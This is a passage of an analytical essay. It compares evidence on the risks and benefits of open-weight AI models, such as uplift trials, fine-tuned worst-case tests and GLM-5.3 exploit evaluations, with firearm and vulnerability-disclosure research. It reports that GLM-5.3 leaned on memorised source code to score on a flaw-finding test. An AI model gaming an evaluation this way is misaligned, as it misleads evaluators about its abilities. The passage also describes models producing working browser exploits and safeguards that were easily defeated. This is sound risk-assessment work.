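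The drawback is that Hong's team measured a stand-in for harm. They counted people who had completed a harmless procedure, whereas Studdert's group counted deaths. Participants had a stocked laboratory from the first day and did not have to find materials, avoid attention or combine the separate tasks into one project. They had also agreed to take part for pay, so the trial doesn't measure how many people would try such a thing for real.

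Skilled users are also missing from the trial. A trained biologist might gain more from a model than a novice would, because they can spot its mistakes and ask better questions, or might gain less, because they need less help. We cannot tell which from a trial of novices. The trial also measures an average, while the harm may depend on the most able one in a thousand of the people who would misuse a model. A trial with 153 participants will probably include nobody that able.

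The participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study between sessions, but a determined group could keep going for years. Models also improve while researchers analyse their data. Hong's team started in June 2025, and newer models were available by the time it published in February 2026. Open models have trailed closed ones by about the same length of time, so such a trial may describe what open models can do by the time people read it, but not what they will be able to do next. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

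### Worst-case tests of open weights

A criminal could fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further, usually on a narrower kind of task. A test of the model as published may therefore understate how dangerous a criminal could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to find out how much more dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become.

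The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating such threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared its performance with that of other open and closed models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" level of the company's safety framework in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not advance the frontier by much. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the net new harm from releasing it would be limited.

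The comparison with other open models is the most relevant to marginal risk. It is less reassuring that gpt-oss fell short of o3, because criminals could use o3 only through OpenAI's service. "Net new harm" means added harm, without subtracting any harm that defenders might prevent. The worst case is only the worst result that one team achieved, and someone may later find a better fine-tuning method and use it on the copies of gpt-oss that people still have.

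Wallace's team had no human participants. Like Braga and Cook, they studied the tool and did not determine how many people would use it or how well.

### The tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was a harder case because it came much closer to the best closed models. When Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026, it said the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model in these skills by letting it practise in controlled environments. Several outside groups tested it that autumn.

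In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Claude Mythos. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports both sets of results.

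An attacker can usually try again, which raises the chance of success above 12 percent. If attempts were independent, GLM-5.3 would succeed at least once in ten attempts 72 percent of the time, and Mythos 78 percent. These figures are probably too high for any one target, since a model that fails once on a flaw may fail in the same way every time. They fit better for an attacker who has many targets and doesn't mind which one is breached. Fasano and colleagues, who had found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to defeat, judged that the model significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users, but added that defenders could benefit from it too.

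The security company Irregular built 13 simulated attacks, based partly on real incidents, and tested GLM-5.3 on them. Each attack had several stages that depended on one another. The model completed three of the attacks at least once and refused none. AsiaOne reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but well short of that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment that was not identical.

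Irregular also checked how the model reached its answers in a different test, which involved finding flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model made some use of its memory of the original code in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that the company examined. Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Remembering the original code makes planted flaws easier to find, so the score may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do on private code it had never seen.

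Japan's AI Safety Institute almost made the opposite mistake. Its test used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, each worth up to 16 points. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, averaged 2.80. The testers then found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After they corrected the settings of their test software and ran both models again, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

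In the first run, GLM-5.3 appeared to be worse at hacking than GLM-5.2. The corrected run suggests that it is much better at hacking than existing open models, since CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable of these when it came out in June. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level of attack on eight of the 41 flaws, and GLM-5.2 on none. CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.3 on this test was higher, at about 9.8, but CAISI took the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one.

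The institute added that the flaws were already public, so the model might have seen solutions to them in training. The institute had also run V8 alone, without a full browser's other protections.

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap in complete browsers without a skilled hacker to guide it (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The patch gap is the time between the publication of a repair and users receiving it, during which the repair can reveal the flaw to attackers. The model could use only information available when each browser version came out.

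The model produced a working attack against each of the six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Opening a prepared web page would have given the attacker access to files on the visitor's computer. None of the companies that hosted the model blocked the work. The most recent attacks depended on a previously unknown flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

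Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, and the model failed every time. The Japanese institute had seen the same model take control of Chrome's engine when the engine ran alone, so the browser's other protections may explain some of the difference, though the two teams used different flaws and methods.

The failed attempts on Chrome offer limited reassurance. If each attempt cost $1,000, as the successful ones on Firefox did, the researchers made 100 attempts. If those attempts were independent and each had a 3 percent chance of success, all 100 would still fail about one time in 20. An attacker with the same chance would spend about $33,000 on average for each success, which a criminal group could afford. Epoch says the failure is not strong evidence that more advanced prompts or stronger open models would also fail. The estimate should still include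 the Chrome failures, because a reader who heard only about Firefox would think browsers in general were easier to attack than Epoch found them to be.

The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A lone beginner would have to pay for at least some of that preparation or get the finished setup from someone else. Once one person shares a setup, everyone who uses it after that pays closer to $1,000.

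Epoch had no control group of people trying the same thing without GLM-5.3. Its researchers say, plausibly, that such attacks used to need considerable time and expertise, or access to closed frontier models, but they did not measure how much time or expertise. The experiment shows what the model can do under certain conditions. Measuring uplift would also require knowing what the same attacker could have done with GLM-5.2 or with no model. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

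### From one step to a completed crime

Most of these tests cover only part of a crime. Someone who used the Firefox attack would still have had to get people to visit the page and then find a way to profit from their files. A model's effect on the whole crime can be much smaller or much larger than its effect on a single step.

Suppose 1,000 would-be thieves each have to write a working attack, get into a company's network undetected and turn the stolen data into money. Without an AI model, 10 percent manage the first step, half of those manage the second, and 40 percent of those manage the third. That makes 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 20 thefts. If a model doubles the success rate at the first step, 200 people can write an attack instead of 100.

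| | Write an attack | Get in undetected | Make money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to write an attack without the model | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Able to write one only with the model | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Total after the release | 200 | 60 | 22 |

The newcomers could not write an attack by themselves, and they may well be worse than the others at the remaining steps too. In the table, only 10 percent of them get in undetected and 20 percent of those make any money, so they add two thefts to the original 20. That raises the harm by 10 percent, although success at the first step has doubled. If the newcomers were as good as the others at the remaining steps, thefts would double to 40.

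A model that helps a little with every step can do more damage. If it multiplies the success rate at each of the three steps by 1.5 for all 1,000 people, thefts rise by a factor of about 3.4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), from 20 to about 68. A trial of any one step would show an uplift of only 1.5, and a small trial might not detect even that. In Hong's trial, the group with the model did slightly but consistently better on intermediate steps, so that result is worth following up in a larger trial, even though no more of them finished the core tasks.

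If the model also lets each of the 20 thieves who needed no help at the start rob three companies in the time that one used to take, thefts rise from 20 to 60 with no new thieves. This is the instrumentality effect again, and a trial that recruits only novices would miss it. Making the crime easier may also raise the number of people who try it above 1,000.

Studdert's group did not have to make such calculations, because a count of deaths already reflects the effect of every step that led to them. Someone who starts from an uplift trial has to estimate the remaining steps separately, with far less evidence for most of them than for the step the trial tested.

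## Counting protective uses

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people do harm. The net effect also depends on how much harm people prevent with it, which is harder to observe. Firearm researchers started by counting how often civilians use guns to defend themselves, which looked like the easiest part of that problem, but their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 20.

### Two surveys of the same country

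Two well-known estimates of annual defensive gun uses come from very different surveys. The National Crime Victimization Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for the US Justice Department, produced an estimate of about 116,000. *Armed Resistance to Crime* (Kleck and Gertz, 1995) reports about 2.5 million, based on a telephone survey in early 1993.

| | Crime survey | Kleck and Gertz |
|---|---|---|
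| People interviewed | About 100,000 people aged 12 or over | 4,977 adults with a home telephone |
| Who got the self-defence question | Only people who had reported a crime against them | Everyone |
| What interviewers asked | Whether the victim did anything for protection | Whether anyone in the household had used a gun for protection |
| Recall period | Six months | Five years, then the past 12 months |
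| Response rate | About 95 percent | Between 14 and 61 percent |
| Annual estimate | 116,398 | 2,549,862 |

Kleck and Gertz completed interviews at 61 percent of the eligible phone numbers where someone answered. The National Academies committee calculated that the true response rate could be as low as 14 percent, depending on how many of the unanswered numbers also belonged to eligible households. Nobody knows whether the people who did not take part used guns as often as those who did.

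Suppose a woman shows her gun to a man who is following her, and he walks away. Interviewers for the crime survey will probably never hear about it, because she has no crime from their list to report. If he had tried to rob her first, they would ask what she did to protect herself, but she would have to mention the gun without being asked about it.

Kleck and Gertz think many people would not tell the crime survey that they had used a gun in self-defence, because the interviewers work for the federal government and know the respondent's name and address. Most people also could not legally carry a gun away from home, where 88 percent of the survey's violent crimes took place in 1992, so mentioning one could mean confessing to a crime. Smith, in *A call for a truce in the DGU war* (the initials stand for defensive gun use), doubts this explanation, since people tend to cooperate unusually well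 with Census interviewers. He agrees that the crime survey's estimate is too low, because it leaves out offences such as trespassing and has no direct question about guns, but he thinks Kleck and Gertz's estimate is too high.

One of his reasons is telescoping, the tendency to remember events as more recent than they were. In a Census Bureau test, respondents placed 21 percent of crimes that had happened a month or two before the recall period inside it. Kleck and Gertz calculated that correcting for an error of this size would cut their estimate to 2.1 million, but argued that forgotten incidents more than offset it. Smith thinks people are unlikely to forget something so memorable within a year. When he averaged comparable surveys, he got 1.8 to 2.0 million uses a year from questions about the past year, and 0.9 to 1.4 million from questions about the past five years.

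### Rare events and false reports

David Hemenway, a health-policy researcher at Harvard, raised a more basic objection in 1997. When an event is rare, nearly everyone in a survey has not experienced it. If even a small share of them mistakenly say they have, they can outnumber the people who say so truthfully.

Suppose a survey interviews 5,000 adults, 3 of whom used a gun defensively in the past year. The United States had roughly 190 million adults in 1993, so that rate implies about 114,000 users nationally, close to the crime survey's figure. If all 3 report their use, and 1.25 percent of the other 4,997 wrongly report one, the survey will count 3 + 62 = 65 users, which scales to about 2.5 million nationally. The estimate is about 22 times too high even though nearly 99 percent of respondents answered correctly. False denials can't offset the false reports, because only 3 people could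 make them.

Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, replied that Hemenway had assumed his conclusion by starting with so few true users. They also argued that a false yes is much harder to give than a false no. A respondent could hide a defensive use just by saying "no", but to invent one he had to answer as many as 19 further questions consistently, on an unexpected call from a stranger. The stories were also rather less dramatic than one would expect if they were invented, since only 24 percent of the defenders said they had fired and 8 percent said they had wounded someone.

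They offered their own set of assumptions, in which half the true users conceal what they did. The table scales both sets up to 190 million adults.

| Among 5,000 respondents | True users | True users who say yes | False reports | Survey estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 | 3 | 62 | 2.5 million | 114,000 |
| Kleck and Gertz's alternative | 96 | 48 | 10 | 2.2 million | 3.6 million |

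(Kleck and Gertz state that their figures produce a survey rate of 1.32 percent, but 58 reports out of 5,000 is 1.16 percent. The estimate is too low either way.) Two sets of assumptions that differ thirtyfold on the true rate lead to nearly the same survey result, so we can't tell from the survey which is right.

For evidence, Kleck and Gertz cited research on illegal drug use, where people's answers can be checked against hair or urine tests. In one study of 114 arrestees, 85 tested positive for cocaine. Of those, 61 had denied using it, while nobody who tested negative had claimed to use it. This is good evidence that people hide illegal behaviour, but poor evidence about false reports of rare events, because only 29 of the arrestees tested negative. If each of them had a 1.25 percent chance of falsely claiming to use cocaine, there would still be about a 70 percent chance of finding no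 false claims. People may also be prouder of having defended themselves than of using cocaine.

The 19 questions also have a gap, because someone who describes a real incident from 18 months ago can answer all of them consistently, and truthfully except for the date.

Hemenway also pointed out that the defenders' answers implied they wounded or killed about 207,000 offenders a year, while emergency rooms treated only about 100,000 people for non-fatal gun injuries of every kind. Kleck and Gertz answered that wounded criminals avoid hospitals, and that the 207,000 estimate was based on just 17 respondents. They had already doubted the estimate because it implied that 53 percent of the defenders who shot at someone hit him, compared with 37 percent in a review of police shootings.

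The National Academies committee thought it premature to reject the estimate on such grounds. It knew of no factual basis for saying whether reporting errors made either survey's estimate too high or too low. Kleck pointed to 19 surveys that had all produced large numbers, but the committee "found no comfort in numbers", because surveys that ask similar questions in similar ways can all have the same error.

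### Putting both sets of questions to the same people

A better approach is to vary one difference between the surveys and keep the rest the same. McDowall, Loftin and Presser (2000), in *Measuring Civilian Defensive Firearm Use*, did this in a telephone survey of about 3,000 households. Half the participants answered the crime survey's questions first and then those from the other surveys, and half answered them in the reverse order. Sampling, confidentiality and recall period were the same for both sets of questions, so they could not explain a gap between the answers.

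The direct questions produced about three times as many reports of defensive use. If that ratio held nationally, asking everyone directly would raise the estimate from 116,000 to about 350,000. Other differences would have to account for the remaining sevenfold gap. The ratio is only a rough guide because the sample deliberately overrepresented gun owners.

McDowall and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of survey measure responses to largely different provocations, and warned against comparing defensive uses from one kind with crimes from the other. Kleck and Gertz had done this. They compared their estimate of 2.5 million defensive uses with the crime survey's figure of at most 554,000 gun crimes, and concluded that defence was several times as common as crime. But Hemenway and Azrael (2000) took both figures from the same respondents and found that far more people reported being threatened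 with a gun than reported using one to protect themselves.

### Counts from the 2020s

More recent surveys have not closed the gap. In *2021 National Firearms Survey*, English (2022) surveyed about 54,000 adults online, including 16,708 gun owners, and estimated 1.67 million defensive uses a year. In *A Critique of Findings on Gun Ownership, Use, and Imagined Use*, Azrael et al. (2025) judged the survey's methods too seriously flawed to produce a reliable annual count. English (2024), who had not yet submitted his results to a journal, had welcomed an earlier version of their critique as the first serious scholarly response. In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, English (2026) reported that a second survey in the summer of 2026 raised his estimate to 2.2 million. He filed the brief with the Supreme Court in support of people challenging bans on certain rifles.

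His definition is broad. According to American Rifleman's *A New Armed Citizen Survey That is Endlessly Fascinating—and Politically Incorrect* (2026), he asked gun owners whether they had ever defended themselves, their household or their property with a gun "even if it was not fired or displayed". Animals were the threat in 8.4 percent of the incidents. If the same share applies to the 2.2 million uses, about 185,000 were against animals, which is more than the crime survey's entire estimate. Kleck and Gertz had excluded animals and counted a use only if the defender at least mentioned the gun to an opponent.

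According to *2026 National Firearms Survey of AR-15 Hunters Who Don't Exist*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, answers to the 2026 survey imply that 36 million Americans hunt each year, whereas the federal government counts 14 million. The two figures may be based on different definitions of hunting. If they aren't, respondents overstated a common and legal activity by a factor of more than two, and might do the same with a rarer one, such as defensive gun use.

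Anestis, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use*, surveyed 3,000 adults who had access to a gun. Of these, 91.7 percent had never used one defensively, and fewer than 1 percent had done so in the past year. They concluded that policy debates centred on defensive use misstate the risks of having a gun. Twenty respondents, or 0.7 percent, had shown a gun to someone threatening them in the past year. If about 38 percent of the country's 264 million adults have access to a gun, as in this survey, that still comes to roughly 700,000 people. This is about ten times the average of 61,000 to 65,000 uses a year that Anestis and colleagues cite from 35 years of the crime survey. Hemenway's objection also applies to this estimate, since 15 false reports among the 20 would account for most of it.

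*Lifetime Prevalence of Nonfatal Firearm Victimization, Offensive Gun Use, and Defensive Gun Use* uses a 2025 survey of 7,034 adults to measure both harm and defence. Over their lifetimes, 5.2 percent had used a gun offensively, 12.6 percent had used one defensively, and 31.5 percent had been victims of someone else's gun use. These figures are more comparable with one another than Kleck and Gertz's two figures are, though people may be less willing to admit an offence than to describe an injury. They do not provide an annual count.

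People who reported using a gun offensively often reported using one defensively too. The odds of having used a gun defensively were 34 times as high for people who had used one offensively as for those who had not. If this ratio is not adjusted for other traits, about three quarters of the offensive users had also used a gun defensively. They may have lived among violent people and needed protection more often, or they may have described some of their own aggression as defence. Others may have said yes to every question.

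The 2025 survey implies that 33.3 million adults have used a gun defensively at some time, and English's 2026 survey gives 33.1 million for gun owners alone. Anestis's survey implies only about 8 million. Anestis and colleagues asked only about defensive use against people who were threatening the respondent or someone else, and this narrower definition may again explain part of the fourfold gap.

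### From a defensive use to a harm prevented

Even a perfect count of defensive uses would not measure how much harm they prevented. Anestis points out in Rutgers' *Defensive Firearm Use Is Far Less Common Than Exposure to Gun Violence* that a person who seems threatening may not be a threat, and that people do not always need a gun to deal with a real one. The National Academies committee noted that some defensive uses may legally be aggravated assaults. If two men draw guns on each other in an argument, each may later tell an interviewer that he defended himself. Their answers would add two defensive uses to the count, though perhaps neither prevented any harm.

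Kleck and Gertz asked defenders what would have happened without the gun. Of these, 15.7 percent thought someone would almost certainly have died, which scales up to as many as 400,000 incidents a year. They accepted that nobody could know how many of these beliefs were right, but noted that if even a tenth were, guns would save more lives than they took, based on the 38,323 gun deaths of all kinds in 1991. That conclusion depends on the disputed count of defensive uses. Applying the same 15.7 percent and one-tenth to the crime survey's 116,000 uses gives about 1,800 lives saved.

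Researchers can also compare what happened to victims who responded in different ways. In crime-survey data on robberies, 12.8 percent of victims who defended themselves with a gun were injured, compared with 23.6 percent of those who did nothing. Victims who used a gun lost property in 15.2 percent of cases, compared with 83.6 percent for those who did nothing. If the gun caused the whole difference, 100 defensive uses in robberies would prevent about 11 injuries and 68 property losses. But victims may use a gun mainly when they have time and a clear advantage, or mainly when they are in serious danger, and these possibilities bias the comparison in opposite directions. The committee also noted that Kleck treats the crime survey as accurate for this comparison but rejects its count of defensive uses.

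American Rifleman, a National Rifle Association magazine, repeats English's argument that a successful defence leaves no crime for police or crime surveys to record. This is only partly right, because crime survey interviewers do hear about many failed crimes. The robbery figures above come from such a survey, and most of the victims in them who had guns lost nothing. But interviewers don't hear about offenders who leave before doing anything a victim would report as a crime.

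Deterrence is even harder to count. The committee imagined a person who always carries a handgun in a visible holster and asked how many times this person had "used" it. The answer could be never or every day, and a better questionnaire would not settle the question. To measure deterrence, researchers have to look for changes in the crime rate instead.

### From flaws found to attacks prevented

People who defend software with AI also report large counts. Z.ai's figure is 2,436 reported flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found with AI. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (*Infosecurity Magazine*, November 2026).

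Z.ai's figure of 2,436 counts reports, while Anthropic's 217 counts repairs, so the elevenfold difference doesn't show that Z.ai did more for defenders. Anthropic's ledger has 5,083 reports, about twice Z.ai's figure. The ledger showed that maintainers had fixed only about 4 percent of them, though some of the reports may have been recent and some repairs may not yet have been recorded.

A repair is still several steps from a prevented attack. The following numbers are invented.

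| Stage | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| Someone reports the flaw | 1,000 |
| It is real and new to the maintainers | 800 |
| The maintainers publish a fix | 400 |
| Most users install the fix in time | 300 |
| Attackers would otherwise have exploited the flaw | 6 |
| Nobody else would have fixed it in time | 4 |

A developer could truthfully announce 1,000 reported flaws, but only the last 4 belong in an estimate of harm prevented. Those 4 may still matter, since a single flaw in a common web server can lead to thousands of break-ins. An analyst therefore needs to know how many such flaws there were, which ones they were, and how many machines they would have exposed.

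Hemenway's arithmetic also applies to the search for software flaws. Suppose a model checks 100,000 pieces of code, of which 100 contain a serious flaw. It finds 80 of those and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest. The maintainers then receive 80 + 999 = 1,079 reports, of which only about 7 percent are real, and have to spend time on the other 93 percent. Software researchers can test a report by running the attack on a test machine, whereas firearm researchers cannot rerun a confrontation from the year before. A count of flaws reproduced this way deserves much more trust than a count of reports.

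The fix itself can lead to attacks during the patch gap, as Epoch AI's work on Firefox showed. An analyst should subtract any such attacks that would not have happened without the discovery.

Unlike a deterred robbery, a prevented attack on software sometimes leaves a record. If a criminal attacks a server that already has the fix, the server's log may record the attempt. This is close to direct evidence of a prevented break-in, provided that no other protection would have stopped the attack. But criminals often send the same attack automatically to huge numbers of machines, some of them many times. Counting every attempt as a prevented break-in would repeat the mistake of treating every displayed gun as a life saved. It would be better to count each otherwise vulnerable machine once, and to use the break-in rate at similar machines without the fix to estimate how many attacks would have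 succeeded.

### How much of the work needed open weights

A prevented attack counts in favour of publishing weights only if defenders could not have prevented it with a closed model. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so the repairs that resulted from using them show what AI can do for defenders but are not evidence for open release. The same goes for the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that selected defenders found with Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai does publish weights, but a developer can run its own model on other people's software and report what it finds without publishing the weights. Any flaws Z.ai found this way are therefore a benefit of building the model, not of publishing its weights.

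Other cases are better evidence for open weights. Hugging Face used an open model after the July 2026 break-in because closed models blocked its questions. Firms that are not allowed to send their code to an outside service would also need an open model, as would maintainers who cannot afford a closed model or are not among the defenders its developer has selected. The previously unknown Firefox flaw that Epoch AI reported was found in work with GLM-5.3, but fixing it would count fully as a benefit of open weights only if every closed model would have missed the flaw, found it too late or blocked the request.

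A randomised trial would be more informative than asking defenders whether they would have managed without open weights, because their answers would be guesses, like those of the gun owners who believed they had saved a life. Researchers could give some maintainers an open model and others a safeguarded closed one, let both groups work on similar software for the same number of weeks, and count the reproduced flaws that each group fixed. The difference would measure what open weights add to repairs. Firms that cannot use a closed service would need a separate study, with a control group that has only older tools.

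## How attackers and defenders respond to wider access

A trial that gives some maintainers an open model and others a closed one measures how the model affects each maintainer while attackers behave as before. After a real release, attackers have the model too, and each side responds to the other. Attackers may switch from software that has become hard to attack to programs nobody has checked. Maintainers who expect more attacks may fix flaws faster. Adding up effects measured on separate people leaves out these responses, just as comparing armed and unarmed households leaves out burglars who start to carry guns.

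### Deterrence and displacement

Lott and Mustard's case for right-to-carry laws depends on robbers not knowing who is armed, so that people who carry guns also protect those who don't.

As support, Lott and Mustard cited figures showing that residents were at home in almost half of burglaries in Canada and Britain, which have strict gun laws, but in only 13 percent of those in the United States. They also cited interviews with prisoners in ten American states, 56 percent of whom said that criminals would not attack someone they knew to be armed. Neither figure is much evidence about carry laws. The countries differ in many ways besides their gun laws, burglars worry about guns kept at home rather than guns carried in public, and a robber facing a concealed gun doesn't know that his victim is armed.

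Criminals deterred from one crime may commit another instead. Lott and Mustard found that after states passed right-to-carry laws, offenders switched to property crimes in which they were unlikely to meet the victim. In *Shooting Down the More Guns, Less Crime Hypothesis*, Ayres and Donohue (2002) rejected the claim that these laws reduce violent crime, but they called a rise in certain property crimes the most robust finding in the state data. If a robber switches to theft, the law's benefit is the harm of the robbery minus the harm of the theft.

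Criminals can also respond by moving to another area. Reason's *Gun Shy* (1998) describes an analysis by Bronars and Lott of counties without a right-to-carry law whose neighbours had one. It found that, in the short term, the neighbours' laws raised murders in these counties by 9.4 percent and robberies by 7.1 percent. Bronars and Lott concluded that criminals were going where they were less likely to meet armed victims. That explanation is less convincing for murder than for robbery, since many killers know their victims. If robbers do move, this distorts comparisons between counties, because ten robberies moving across a county line widen the gap between the two counties by 20 while the total stays the same.

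In December 2008, a Memphis newspaper published a searchable online database of Tennesseans with handgun carry permits, listing their names, ages and zip codes, so burglars could find out which areas had more permit holders. *Guns, Privacy, and Crime* (Acquisti and Tucker, 2022) found that burglaries in the city then fell in zip codes with more permits and rose in those with fewer. This is better evidence of deterrence than prisoners' opinions, because it concerns what burglars did. But it also suggests that armed neighbourhoods gained partly at the expense of unarmed ones. Lott and Mustard expected unarmed people to be protected too, but that requires criminals not to know who is unarmed.

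Deterrence of this kind probably carries over poorly to computers. A robber who picks an armed victim may get shot, whereas someone attacking servers from another country loses almost nothing by trying one that its owner has already patched. Displacement seems more likely to carry over. If banks use a new model to close their flaws, criminals may turn to small firms that have not closed theirs.

### Arming, theft and police time

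Right-to-carry laws could also raise crime even if no permit holder misused a gun. Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?*, describe several ways this could happen. For example, a robber who expects some victims to be armed has more reason to bring a gun. Only about 40 percent of robberies in their data involved a gun, so many robbers could still start bringing one.

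People who carry guns take them to places where thieves can reach them, especially parked cars. Donohue and colleagues cite a working paper by Stephen Billings, which found that permit holders in one North Carolina county were about 3.7 times as likely to have a gun stolen as similar people without permits. Police also have to handle permits, gun thefts, accidental shootings and armed quarrels between drivers, which leaves less time for solving other crimes. Officers who expect to encounter more guns may avoid risky but useful work.

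To test the effects on theft and policing, Donohue and colleagues used FBI data on 217 cities from 1979 to 2019. They compared changes in cities where a right-to-carry law took effect with changes in cities without one. They concentrated on 65 cities with an average population above 250,000. In these cities, they estimate that the laws raised violent crime by about 20 percent and the value of stolen guns by about 50 percent. They also estimate that the laws lowered the clearance rate, the share of violent crimes that police solve, by about 9 percent, which would take a city from the average of 40 percent to about 37 percent.

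A general rise in crime could produce both results, because thieves who steal more of everything also steal more guns, and busier police solve a smaller share of cases. Adjusting for other stolen property shrank the rise in gun theft to about 36 percent. Adjusting for violent crime shrank the fall in the clearance rate to 8 percent, which was just short of statistical significance.

The evidence that these changes caused the rise in violent crime is weaker. Across 39 cities, violent crime tended to rise more where gun theft rose more and where clearance rates fell more, but neither relationship was statistically significant. If the estimates are taken at face value, the two mechanisms explain about 28 percent of the rise.

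These estimates also changed between versions of the paper. The original, *More Guns, More Unintended Consequences* by Donohue, Cai and colleagues, estimated that gun theft rose 35 percent and clearance rates fell 13 percent. It covered 47 cities and attributed about two thirds of the rise in violent crime to these two mechanisms, according to NCJA's *Study Finds Right to Carry Laws Lead to Higher Gun Crime*. The journal version, *Why do right to carry laws increase violence?* (Donohue, Cai and colleagues, 2025), calls gun theft a likely cause and describes the evidence on clearance rates as more tentative.

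*Gun Theft and Crime* gives reasons to doubt that stolen guns matter much to crime. Thefts make up only about 1 percent of gun transactions in the United States. Less than 3 percent of the crime guns that Chicago police recovered had been reported stolen to them. If stolen guns were 3 percent of the guns used in crime, a 50 percent rise in theft would add only 1.5 percent to the supply of crime guns. The true share is probably higher, because some owners don't report thefts and many guns come from outside the city. Donohue and colleagues cite studies in which 60 to 70 percent of the guns recovered in Chicago and Boston came from other states.

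Some of these responses have counterparts in computing. Criminals have more reason to adopt AI once their targets use it. Software maintainers who sort through thousands of false bug reports have less time for real ones, just as police who process gun permits have less time for other work. Theft matters only for closed models, since anyone can download an open one.

### What happens after someone publishes a software flaw

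Security researchers have long argued over whether to publish the flaws they find. Supporters say publication pushes software makers to fix their products and lets users take precautions. Opponents say it helps attackers.

Publication seems to speed up repairs. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) summarizes two earlier papers that Arora and Telang wrote with other co-authors. One used records from SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, and from CERT, an organisation that receives reports of flaws and warns the public. It found that software makers released patches sooner when a flaw became public early, and sooner still when CERT published it. The other, a theoretical analysis, concluded that neither secrecy nor instant publication is best. A deadline after which the flaw becomes public gives the maker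 time to prepare a patch and a reason to finish it.

Arora and colleagues tested whether publishing a flaw also increases attacks. They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers that make attacks easy to recognize because they have no legitimate users. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret when the study began, so the researchers could compare attacks before and after publication.

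Arora and colleagues found that publishing a software flaw added an average of 0.74 attacks per computer per day, compared with keeping it secret. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public cut attacks by 0.48 a day. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw, which also reveals the flaw, added 0.25 attacks a day, though chance could explain the increase. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but 16 days after one was published with a patch. They concluded that attackers were studying the patches to learn how to exploit the flaws.

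These averages rest on little data, since only 44 of the study's 328 flaws attracted any attacks. The 0.74 is an average of eight comparisons between successive periods. Five of them average about zero, so the whole effect comes from the other three, which all end in January 2003. In a regression that compared each flaw with itself over time, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day, and patching a public flaw appeared to add 0.17 attacks instead of preventing any. Once the researchers allowed for the time since publication and since the patch, patching a public flaw again reduced attacks. The finding that publication increases attacks is therefore more believable than the estimated size of the increase, and the effect of patches is less certain.

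Honeypots also record attempted break-ins, but the harm depends on how many succeed. Suppose publication doubles the attempts on a flaw from 100 to 200, and attackers choose targets at random and succeed against every unpatched machine. Break-ins then fall from 100 to 80 if 60 percent of users install the patch, but rise to 120 if only 40 percent do. Attackers who can search for unpatched machines will succeed more often, because they don't waste attempts on patched ones.

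Publishing a working attack helps criminals more than publishing a description of the flaw. SC Media reported that the security company Trustwave, which ran honeypots in six countries, saw attackers exploit one prominent flaw six days after someone posted sample code. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* covers research that followed attackers and defenders for 15 months. Attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them for about nine of those months, and defenders were ahead for the rest. The researchers found that the timing of the code's release could give either side the advantage.

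AI may shorten the time users have to install an update before criminals attack. If criminals can work as fast as GLM-5.3, whose fastest attack in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment took 12 hours, a user who waits two weeks to install an update is much less safe than one who waited that long in 2003.

### When publishing helps defenders more

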